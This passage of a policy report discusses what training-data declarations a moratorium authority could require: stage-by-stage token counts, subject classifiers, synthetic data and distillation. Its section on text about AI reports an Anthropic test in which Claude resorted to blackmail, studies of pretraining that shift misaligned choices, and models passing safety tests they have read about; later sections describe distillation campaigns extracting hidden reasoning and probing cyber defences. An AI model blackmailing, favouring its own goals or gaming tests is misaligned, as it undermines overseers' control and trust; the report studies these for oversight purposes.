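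A moratorium's authority would have an advantage over the AI Office because it could review a summary before training starts. The Commission receives the summary when the model is already on sale, and must then request, review and negotiate while customers use it. Under the written approval that Scher and colleagues propose, a run with an incomplete declaration would not start. Under the web version's 30-day rule, the authority would keep this advantage only if officials noticed vague descriptions of sources, such as "region-specific portals", in time.

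## Listing the sources and measuring the subject mix

Two developers could honestly report precise but very different figures for the same data if one counted the text it had stored and the other counted the tokens its model trained on. To make declarations comparable, the authority overseeing a moratorium would have to decide, before issuing a form, which training stages to cover, what unit to count in, how to group the sources and how to sort the text by subject.

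### Which stages to cover

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and post-training. It uses the same procedure as pre-training, but on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection of text, often rich in mathematics and code. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts by stage for two unusually well-documented models, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory.

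| Stage | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 trillion tokens (71%) | 5.93 trillion (97%) |
| Mid-training, including training on long documents | 3.2 trillion (28%) | 150 billion (2%) |
| Post-training | 37.5 billion (0.3%) | 45 billion (0.7%) |

A declaration limited to pre-training would cover 97% of Olmo 3's tokens but leave out the examples that taught the model to follow instructions. Stages with the same name can also differ greatly in size. "Mid-training" accounts for more than a quarter of SmolLM3's tokens but about a fortieth of Olmo 3's, partly because the comparison had to group several of SmolLM3's stages under that name.

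Merging all the stages into one total would also hide the subject mix of the smaller stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the team's technical report, states that mathematics written by AI models makes up about 19% of the 100-billion-token mid-training mix, and code another 20%. If that mix were combined with the pre-training data, those 19 billion tokens of mathematics would be only 0.3% of the total. Yet the team saved exercises and question-and-answer material for the late stages partly because such data has an outsized effect on test results. A developer should therefore list the stages in order, each with its own total and subject mix.

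Reinforcement learning needs a separate line in the summary. The first reinforcement learning run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about five days. After the release, the team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 graphics processors and published the result as Olmo 3.1. Continuing a run requires no new documents, so the two models could have identical document lists. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need to know how many tasks were used and how many tokens the model generated while attempting them.

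The hardest case is a developer that starts from an existing model. The EU's solution is to link to the original model's summary, which doesn't work if nobody published one. Hugging Face built SmolLM3 by modifying an earlier model, and SmolLM3's summary gives no details of that model. Blankvoort and colleagues assumed the earlier model predated the EU's deadline, were unsure what the law required, and deducted no points for the omission.

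This gap would matter much more for a moratorium. If a company adds 2 billion tokens of hospital notes to an open model trained on 10 trillion, its own data is 0.02% of the total. Besides the link, its declaration would need the exact version of the open model and an estimate of how many tokens that model was trained on. If the original developer published nothing, the company should write "unknown" rather than leave a blank, which a reader may take for zero. The reviewer would then have to assume that the model could have learned any subject.

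### Stored text and training text

A developer could honestly report several different sizes for its web data, depending on when it measures the data. For Olmo 3, the team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. It removed spam, non-English pages and pages of unsuitable length, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, or 8.14 trillion tokens. The final pre-training mix contains 4.51 trillion tokens of this web text.

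The shares also change. The next table compares the text the Olmo team kept after filtering with the final pre-training mix, where a repeated document counts each time it appears.

| Source | Kept after filtering | Share | In the training mix | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion tokens | 87.4% | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 805 billion | 13.6% |
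| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 1.5% | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages on mathematics | 34.1 billion | 0.4% | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers with typeset formulas | 21.4 billion | 0.2% | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | | 5.93 trillion | |

Code makes up 1.5% of the text the team stored and 6.9% of the text it used, so judging the model by the stored text would underestimate the share of code by a factor of nearly five.

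The team chose these proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures, fitting formulas to their test results and calculating which mixture would do best in the full run without repeating any one source more than roughly four to seven times. It also repeated the best web pages. In one example from the report, the team drops the 40% of pages with the lowest quality scores and includes the top 5% seven times. The previous generation, OLMo 2, had mid-training mixes of three sizes. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its developers used their mathematics data twice in the mix of 100 billion tokens and four times in the mix of 300 billion.

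How a developer counts repeated documents can determine whether a run is legal. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 stopped pre-training after 5.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, this took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just above the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. Counting each document only once would have lowered the total by about 0.4 trillion tokens for the code, mathematics and scientific papers alone, putting the run just under the ceiling.

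A model can process a token without learning from it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on harmful documents with one that was not, keeping everything else equal. Both models processed the same sequence of text, but the corrections for the harmful documents were switched off in one of them, so it spent computation on those tokens without learning from predicting them. A developer that uses this technique should declare both the total tokens processed, which a reviewer can check against the FLOP, and the total tokens the model learned to predict, which is the right basis for the subject mix.

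Token counts also depend on how each developer chooses to split text. The filtered web pages for Olmo 3 contained 36.5 trillion bytes, or about 4.5 bytes per token, but other software would divide the same pages into a different number of tokens. Adding the size in bytes to the form would remove this problem with almost no extra work.

### Grouping the sources

The EU's six groups would need some changes for an exempted run. Examples written by paid experts currently fall into the box for other sources, and reinforcement learning has no heading. Synthetic data needs separate rules because it always derives from another source. The authority could ask for the following, along with the number of tokens the model trained on from each source.

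| Source | What the developer would state |
|---|---|
| Web crawl | Name of the archive or crawler, editions or months, a file of domains with token counts |
| Public datasets | Name and version of each |
| Licensed data | Type of supplier, type of material, period it covers |
| User data | Which service it came from, who agreed to the use |
| Commissioned human data | Who wrote the examples, what skill they teach, how many there are |
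| Reinforcement learning tasks and environments | Number of tasks, their subjects, how a grader scores them, what software the model can operate |

An environment is the setting in which the model attempts a task, such as a simulated computer on which it can run programs. Environments should be described separately because a short task can teach a model a great deal. A few thousand exercises in breaking into a simulated network would fit in a tiny file, but a reviewer would want to know about them.

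The list would help an inspector find the data and settle questions of copyright and consent. It would reveal little about content, because its categories describe how a developer obtained a document. More than three quarters of Olmo 3's pre-training tokens come from one source, Common Crawl, which covers many subjects. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text into 24 topics, and the largest, entertainment, had only 8.1%.

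The same document can also fall into different categories depending on which developer reports it. The Olmo team collected its academic PDFs with its own crawler, so in the EU's terms they are scraped data. The team then released its training mix, and any company that downloads it could list the same papers as a public dataset. The mathematics pages in the table are a subset of Common Crawl, so one developer might report them as web data and another under the name of the mathematics collection.

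A complete list of websites wouldn't solve the problem by itself either. Wettig and colleagues found about 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 pages each in their sample, and 14.7 million smaller ones. The EU's form requires the top 10% of domains, which for this sample would be a list of about 1.5 million lines. Software could sort the list, but it would be too long for a person to read, and a site's name doesn't always reveal what is on its pages.

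### Sorting text by subject

To learn what the documents are about, a developer has to classify them. Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer to do this, and the Olmo team later used it. WebOrganizer gives each web page one of 24 topics, such as health or games, and one of 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial.

The team wrote the definitions by hand and refined them after checking how a large language model applied them. It then had Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, label 100,000 pages. Labelling trillions of tokens this way would cost far too much, so the team trained a model with only 140 million parameters to imitate the large one. The small model learned first from a million labels produced by a cheaper model, then from 80,000 of Llama's labels, and then sorted all 200 billion tokens.

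The small model chose the same topic as the large one for 93.5% of the test pages, and for 87.1% in its worst category. For formats, the figures were 91.8% and 80.5%. A reviewer should probably expect somewhat lower agreement in practice, because the test included only pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, which left out 14% of pages for topics and 21% for formats. The test also measured agreement with another model, not with a human reader. The large model's own topic choices matched its earlier ones only 98% of the time when the team shuffled the order of the categories and examples in the prompt. The Olmo team made an even simpler and faster version of the classifier for its much larger collection, so a declaration should name the classifier and its version.

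The subject mix a developer reports depends on when it runs the classifier. In Wettig and colleagues' corpus, science and technology made up 4.1% of the text. They then applied two common quality filters, which keep the highest-scoring pages. The share rose to 15.8% with a filter that favours educational pages, and to 8.4% with one that favours text similar to a reference collection made up mostly of chatbot conversations. All three figures are accurate for the same crawl, but only a figure measured after the last filtering and repetition describes what the model learned from.

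The choice of categories changes the result even more. Wettig and colleagues also had an algorithm divide the corpus into 24 groups, which matched their topics only moderately (0.46 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). They warn that there are "many valid ways to define web taxonomies" and that theirs is not the correct one. Their taxonomy would be nearly useless on the most important points for an exempted run, because it puts biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics and engineering in a single category, science and technology. They suggest splitting that category into disciplines as future work, but an authority could not wait for that.

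### Six subjects to count separately

To answer the reviewer's three questions, an authority would need figures for at least six subjects that a general scheme like WebOrganizer does not show separately or splits across categories.

| Subject | Where WebOrganizer would put it | Why count it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Science and technology, but medicine and veterinary science under health | Needed for vaccines, and for biological weapons |
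| Chemistry | Science and technology, but chemicals as goods under industrial | Needed for medicines, and for poisons |
| Cyber security | No category of its own; probably software, software development or crime | The same knowledge helps defenders and attackers |
| Code | Software development by topic, documentation by format | Suggests a general model if the permitted purpose is narrow |
| AI research | Science and technology or software development | Could help to get around a limit on training |
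| Text about AI systems | Anywhere, from entertainment to politics | May affect how the model behaves |

WebOrganizer assigns only one topic to each page, so it has to put a paper on using AI to design proteins under a single topic. The authority could instead require a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of these six subjects. The paper could then count as both biology and AI research, and the six shares would not have to add up to 100%.

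The developer would also have to run the classifiers on all of the data, including sources with an obvious subject. The GitHub row in the Olmo table lists code at 6.9%, but the web pages also contain programming tutorials and forums, and the team increased the share of pages about software development. Counting code by subject would therefore give a higher figure than copying the GitHub row.

A classifier can greatly overstate the share of a rare subject. Suppose biology is 0.5% of the data, and a classifier finds 90% of the biology documents but wrongly labels 1% of the others as biology. The developer would declare about 1.45% biology, of which 0.45% is correctly labeled and 1% is not. That is nearly three times the true share, although the classifier is right about 99% of the time.

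A reviewer can correct for this with two figures. Precision is the share of documents labelled as biology that really are biology, here 31%. Recall is the share of the biology documents that the classifier finds, here 90%. The correction is:

true share = declared share × precision ÷ recall

In the example, 1.45% × 0.31 ÷ 0.90 gives 0.5% again. The correction works only if the developer measured precision on a random sample of its own training data. On a test set in which half the documents were about biology, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%, and the corrected figure would be far too high.

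### Text about AI systems

The idea behind the last of the six subjects is that a model learns from its training text how AI systems behave, and its developer then tells it that it is an AI system. If most stories about AI in that text are about machines that lie to their makers, the model may do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

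In one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude resorted to blackmail. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company's researchers believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This remains a hypothesis, and Silicon Canals, which had presented it as a proven cause, published a correction on 3 October 2026. The corrected article adds that the pre-training data for later Claude models may have included descriptions of the test, which makes their good results on it harder to interpret.

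Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled experiment. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on roughly 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they removed pages about AI or about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, using a blocklist of terms that flagged 9.3% of the pre-training data. The other two models got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI chooses badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

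The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as the article questions, so the textbook questions are the fairer test. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

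| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the answers, but the evidence that bad examples do harm is mixed. Adding them made no difference to the textbook questions. Removing text about AI helped on both sets, although the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable pages, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other pages. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect.

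Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training and tested them again with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with the good examples made the misaligned choice 9% of the time and the model with ordinary text 34%. The model with the bad examples also did better than the one with ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. A reviewer who saw in the declaration that 1% of the text was about badly behaved AI, and so predicted a worse model, would have been wrong.

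Tice and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's limits. Their models are small, they trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. They also left out reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of how companies train their best models.

Studies also disagree about when such text has the most effect. Tice and colleagues found that adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, models made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time with the late examples and 13.2% with examples throughout. Minder and colleagues found that early exposure mattered for a different kind of text. To about 10% of the pre-training documents, they added short comments in which an imagined assistant reflects on the passage in light of a written set of values. Models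 that saw these comments from the start made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas, but models that saw them only near the end did not improve. The gap between early and late comments was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for one with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. But late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules.

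The comments made up 0.55% of the tokens and were about values and the text at hand, not AI misbehaviour, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. They suggest that a reviewer would need to know how much of this text a developer added and at which stage. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related result from Anthropic, where researchers found that a model's bad behaviour spread more widely after it learned to cheat on graded tasks. Training on documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad conduct in general stopped the spread.

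None of this would let a reviewer predict a model's behaviour from a percentage. The useful items record deliberate choices, such as which documents about AI conduct the developer added or removed, at which stage and why. Descriptions of safety tests should have a line too, because a model that has read about a test may pass it without being safe. The developer's reason matters a great deal for safety research. By the rule of thumb, each of the four models in Tice and colleagues' main experiment took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, enough to need approval under the draft by Scher and colleagues. One of those applications would have declared more than 5 billion tokens about AI systems behaving badly, because the purpose of the run was to train on them.

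### How honest declarations become incomparable

The 9.3% figure for text about AI is larger than the 8.4% for all of science and technology in Wettig and colleagues' corpus after the second filter, even though that corpus comes from the same project as the web data that Tice and colleagues used. Text about AI is very unlikely to outweigh all of science. The figures probably differ because a blocklist catches pages that mention AI anywhere, while WebOrganizer counts only a page's main topic. A developer using WebOrganizer's method would probably have declared a much smaller share for the same data, and both figures would have been honest.

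The table lists this mistake and others that a reviewer might meet, with the sign that gives each one away.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Counting stored text instead of training text | Parameters × tokens × 6 is far from the declared FLOP |
| Counting repeated documents once | The declared FLOP is too high for the number of tokens |
| Leaving out an inherited model | Far too little text for a model of that size, such as 2 billion tokens for 8 billion parameters |
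| Merging the stages | One total and one mix, with no separate line for mid-training or post-training |
| Giving shares of documents instead of tokens | Long documents, such as scientific papers, have an implausibly small share |
| Measuring subjects before the last filter | The subject figures add up to more tokens than the model trained on |
| Counting any mention of a subject instead of the main topic | A narrow subject has a larger share than the broad one it belongs to |
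| Splitting text into tokens differently | The number of bytes per token differs between declarations |

In Olmo 3's stored data, academic PDFs are 1% of the documents but 10.4% of the tokens, because an average PDF has about 9,600 tokens and an average web page about 840. If one developer counted documents and another counted tokens, the same papers would make up a share about ten times larger in the second developer's declaration. If the form asked for both counts, a reviewer could detect this by dividing one by the other.

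A reviewer cannot detect a difference between two developers' classifiers by checking the arithmetic in their declarations. The authority could publish a fixed sample of, say, 10,000 documents, and each developer would run its classifier on the sample and attach the result to its declaration. If one classifier found 3% biology in the sample and another found 5%, a reviewer would know that a similar gap between the two declarations may come from the classifiers rather than the data.

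## Declaring synthetic data and the models that produced it

Synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model produced, can appear under almost any heading in a list of sources, because a developer may download it as a public dataset, buy it from a supplier or generate it in its own data centre. A reviewer would learn little from the simplest remedy, a box on the form for the synthetic share of the training tokens, because developers use "synthetic data" for at least five different things, and a few million tokens from a very capable model can change a new model more than billions from a weak one.

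### What a synthetic share would count

*Text written by a model* is the plainest case, and any developer would count it as synthetic. A developer asks a model for textbooks, stories or exercises and adds the results to the training data, as the Olmo 3 team did with mathematics.

*Rephrased web text* is harder to classify. A model rewrites an existing page, for example as an encyclopaedia entry or a set of questions and answers, so the facts come from the page and the wording from the model. One developer would declare the result as synthetic data, and another as cleaned web data.

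*Answers and reasoning traces from a teacher* are used in distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes out before its final answer. In the standard procedure, according to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher generates the prompts as well as the traces and answers. A synthetic share would include these tokens, though there are usually few of them. It would not capture distribution matching, a variant in which the student learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. People may have written all of the text used in such a run, so a developer could truthfully declare 0% synthetic data even though a teacher supplied the target for every token.

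*AI feedback used as a reward* comes from a model that grades another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The graded model never trains on the grader's words, so a token count would leave the grader out.

A model's own attempts in reinforcement learning are also machine-written text, and some developers would count them as synthetic data. The EU's form does not ask for them because it defines synthetic data as the outputs of another model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned mainly from its own attempts. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), its developers applied reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model, using tasks with checkable answers, without first training it on worked examples.

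Suppose that a developer trains a model on 1 trillion tokens in all, made up as follows.

| Part of the training text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 750 billion |
| Web pages that a model rephrased | 180 billion |
| The model's own attempts in reinforcement learning | 45 billion |
| Textbooks and exercises that another model wrote | 20 billion |
| Answers and reasoning traces from a teacher | 5 billion |

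If the developer counts only what other models wrote from scratch, it declares 25 billion tokens, or 2.5%. Adding the rephrased pages raises the share to 20.5%, and also adding the model's own attempts raises it to 25%. The developer could honestly report any of these figures, though the largest is ten times the smallest. The teacher's examples never come to more than 0.5%, and none of the counts shows the AI grader that scored every attempt. Asking for a separate token count for each kind of synthetic data would remove the ambiguity.

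### How a small run can inherit ability

The limits that Scher and colleagues propose would not count the FLOP used to train a teacher model towards the student model's training run, so distillation could transfer some of the abilities of a model trained above the ceiling to a small, permitted one. Two experiments from early 2025 show that this can take little training.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to turn an ordinary language model into one that reasons at length. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, more than half of them mathematics problems from a single collection, and had a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They cut the set to 1,000 by removing questions that had technical errors or bad formatting, or that either of two ordinary models could answer, and then sampling the rest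 across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces.

The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly released 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team tested it on 30 problems from a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students (AIME 2024), 500 competition problems (MATH500) and 198 PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The table also shows a student of the same size that DeepSeek trained on outputs of its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

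| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| The same after 1,000 examples (s1) | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with longer reasoning forced | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, teacher of s1 | 60.0% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, its teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

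The third row reflects a technique unrelated to training data. Whenever the model tried to stop reasoning, the software could add the word "Wait", and the model continued. The data alone raised the model's score from 8 to 15 of the 30 AIME problems.

This training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for such a cluster. That is about 1/400 of their threshold for approval. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a model on all 59,000 examples. That run took 394 chip-hours, or about a day on the same cluster, and would still have been well below the threshold.

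DeepSeek used far more data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning six open models, four from the Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on 800,000 samples that DeepSeek-R1 had generated. The fine-tuning used only worked examples, with no reinforcement learning. If the samples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass over them would take the largest student, with 70 billion parameters, about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, again below the threshold. But DeepSeek built the teacher, R1, on DeepSeek-V3, whose training went well over the draft's ceiling. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* reports that DeepSeek also tried to train small models directly with reinforcement learning and got worse results than with distillation.

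Which model serves as the teacher seems to matter more than how much text it supplies. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 examples instead of the 1,000 they chose for s1, the AIME score rose from 50.0% to 53.3%, which is one more problem solved. They later remade the set with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and say the resulting model is better. The evidence is inconclusive, since DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student had both a stronger teacher and 800 times as many examples as s1. But a reviewer would learn more from a change of teacher than from a doubling of a run's synthetic share.

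The experiments also show a gap in the draft agreement. Developers would be asked about the teacher only for runs large enough to need approval, and neither of these runs is that large. The authority could close the gap on paper by requiring a declaration from anyone who trains on the outputs of a model above the ceiling, whatever the size of the run, but a 26-minute run would be easy to hide.

### Reports of large-scale copying in 2026

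Leading American AI companies say that competitors already distil their models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and the model's reply) with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

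DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three, shows that a developer can use one teacher model in several ways. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer. Others had Claude grade work against a set of criteria, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning. A third type asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic adds that distillers in general use such access to generate tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks. A form with a single line for text copied from a teacher would miss the grading and probably the tasks.

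The alleged numbers have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation as one of seven areas of harm, alongside cyber operations and biological misuse. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the main figures from that report, which concerns seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
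|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

Anthropic says that Alibaba's operators put a fixed instruction into every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and that Alibaba used the records to fine-tune three generations of its Qwen models. In June, Anthropic had put the campaign at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

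OpenAI similarly told members of Congress in February that it had evidence of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models (Defense One, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation, active since early July, to extract the reasoning that its models normally hide from users. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts involved to people connected with Moonshot AI, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. American security agencies went further than the companies in a September advisory covered by CyberScoop, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese developers' strategy. China has rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies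 warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

These reports deserve some caution because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Nobody has independently published the server logs or training data that would confirm the campaigns. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much text ended up in training, since Muennighoff and colleagues kept 1,000 of their 59,000 examples.

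Researchers write openly about training models on other models' outputs, so the practice is easier to establish than its scale. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, and The Straits Times published the results in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

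Two of the reported methods would also lead developers to list a teacher's outputs under the wrong heading on a form organised by source. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude within ten days and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. If Moonshot trained on those conversations, it could list them as user data. Tom's Hardware reports that developers also buy logs of other people's conversations with leading models. Those logs would look like licensed data. The form would therefore need a question about teachers for every source.

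### How much depends on the student

A developer of an exempted run could object that a teacher's name reveals little by itself, because a student's results also depend on the model it started from. DeepSeek's figures support this, since its six students trained on the same 800,000 samples but got different results.

| Student's starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
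| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |

The largest student did no better on AIME than Qwen models at most half its size, so the starting model matters as well as its size. However, these are final scores, and small models start lower. On mathematics tests, even the smallest student outperformed ordinary models without reasoning training, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

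Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their student could already reason before they trained it. They think its pre-training on trillions of tokens had included large amounts of reasoning, and that training on their 1,000 examples "just activates" that ability. Consistent with this, the student improved greatly even though their automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the teacher's solutions correct. It probably learned a way of working through problems more than it learned mathematics. If so, the final model's abilities came largely from pre-training, which the short run doesn't include. A model with 32 billion parameters passes the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 5.2 trillion tokens, so the starting model may already have been over the limit.

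The gains may also be narrow. Its training data raised the s1 student's score by 23 points on AIME but by less than 8 on the science questions, and DeepSeek's student of the same size shows a similar imbalance. The White House, which has reason to stress the danger, said in an April 2026 memorandum that models from unauthorized distillation campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

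Because of this objection, applicants should declare the starting model, but they should still declare the teacher too. Most applicants for an exemption would probably start from a strong open model, and DeepSeek's students did best when they started from one. Even narrow gains matter if the skill is dangerous. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, and turned to an older model only when Fable's defences proved harder to get past.

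### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also affect a student through text that has no visible connection to what the student learns, which researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated and extended the experiments in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, then ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is, phrased in 50 different ways. The student sometimes answers "cat" far more often than before, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

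Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In an open Qwen model, they found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. They also reported that it disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Nief and colleagues found it for several more animals, but not in Llama 3.1.

Nief and colleagues traced the effect to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common shortcut in fine-tuning. The developer trains a small add-on instead of changing all of the model's parameters, and a number called the rank sets the add-on's size. The effect was strongest at an intermediate rank, which differed from animal to animal, and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all of the parameters.

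It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The next table shows the share of answers that mentioned wolves after training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. Before training, the share was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
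| Qwen prompt | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| No prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

A student model that mentioned wolves in almost every answer under one prompt hardly ever mentioned them under another. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is "an unstable channel for behavioral transmission".

Their explanation is convincing for the open models they tested but less certain for OpenAI's, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The experiments dealt mostly with harmless preferences and with fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence on whether anything similar happens in pre-training. A reviewer can't rule out a teacher's influence by searching a dataset for suspicious content, since the researchers had already removed everything except the numbers. If the summary named the teacher, the starting model and the fine-tuning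 method, the reviewer could at least check whether the known conditions for the effect are present.

### Fields worth asking for

The authority could require one entry for each combination of model and kind of synthetic data, whichever source the data came from.

| Field | What the developer would state | What it would show a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | One of the five kinds, with distribution matching and AI-written tasks listed separately | Which influences a token count would miss |
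| Tokens | Tokens trained on; for AI feedback, the number of attempts graded | How much of the run each kind takes up |
| Purpose | The skill or subject it was meant to improve | Whether it fits the exemption |
| Teacher | Name, exact version, dates of use | What the student could have learned |
| Teacher's training compute | FLOP, with the source of the figure, or "unknown" | Whether the teacher was above the ceiling |
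| Selection | Rules for keeping or discarding outputs, and any models that applied them | Whether the developer aimed at new abilities |

Declaring the exact version matters because developers change teacher models quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Declaring each model's purpose distinguishes models with very different roles. In the Shanghai experiment, for example, o1 supplied the answers and GPT-4o mini translated them.

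Selection deserves a separate field because it can matter as much as quantity. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 examples at random from the same teacher, the student solved 11 of the 30 AIME problems instead of 15. That is weak evidence on such a small test, but a student trained on a set chosen only for variety solved just 8, the same as the model before this training. A reviewer could also have learned from their selection rules what the data was for, because the researchers kept only questions that the student couldn't yet answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted those questions by subject and graded the test answers but wrote none of the training text, so it would appear only in the selection field.

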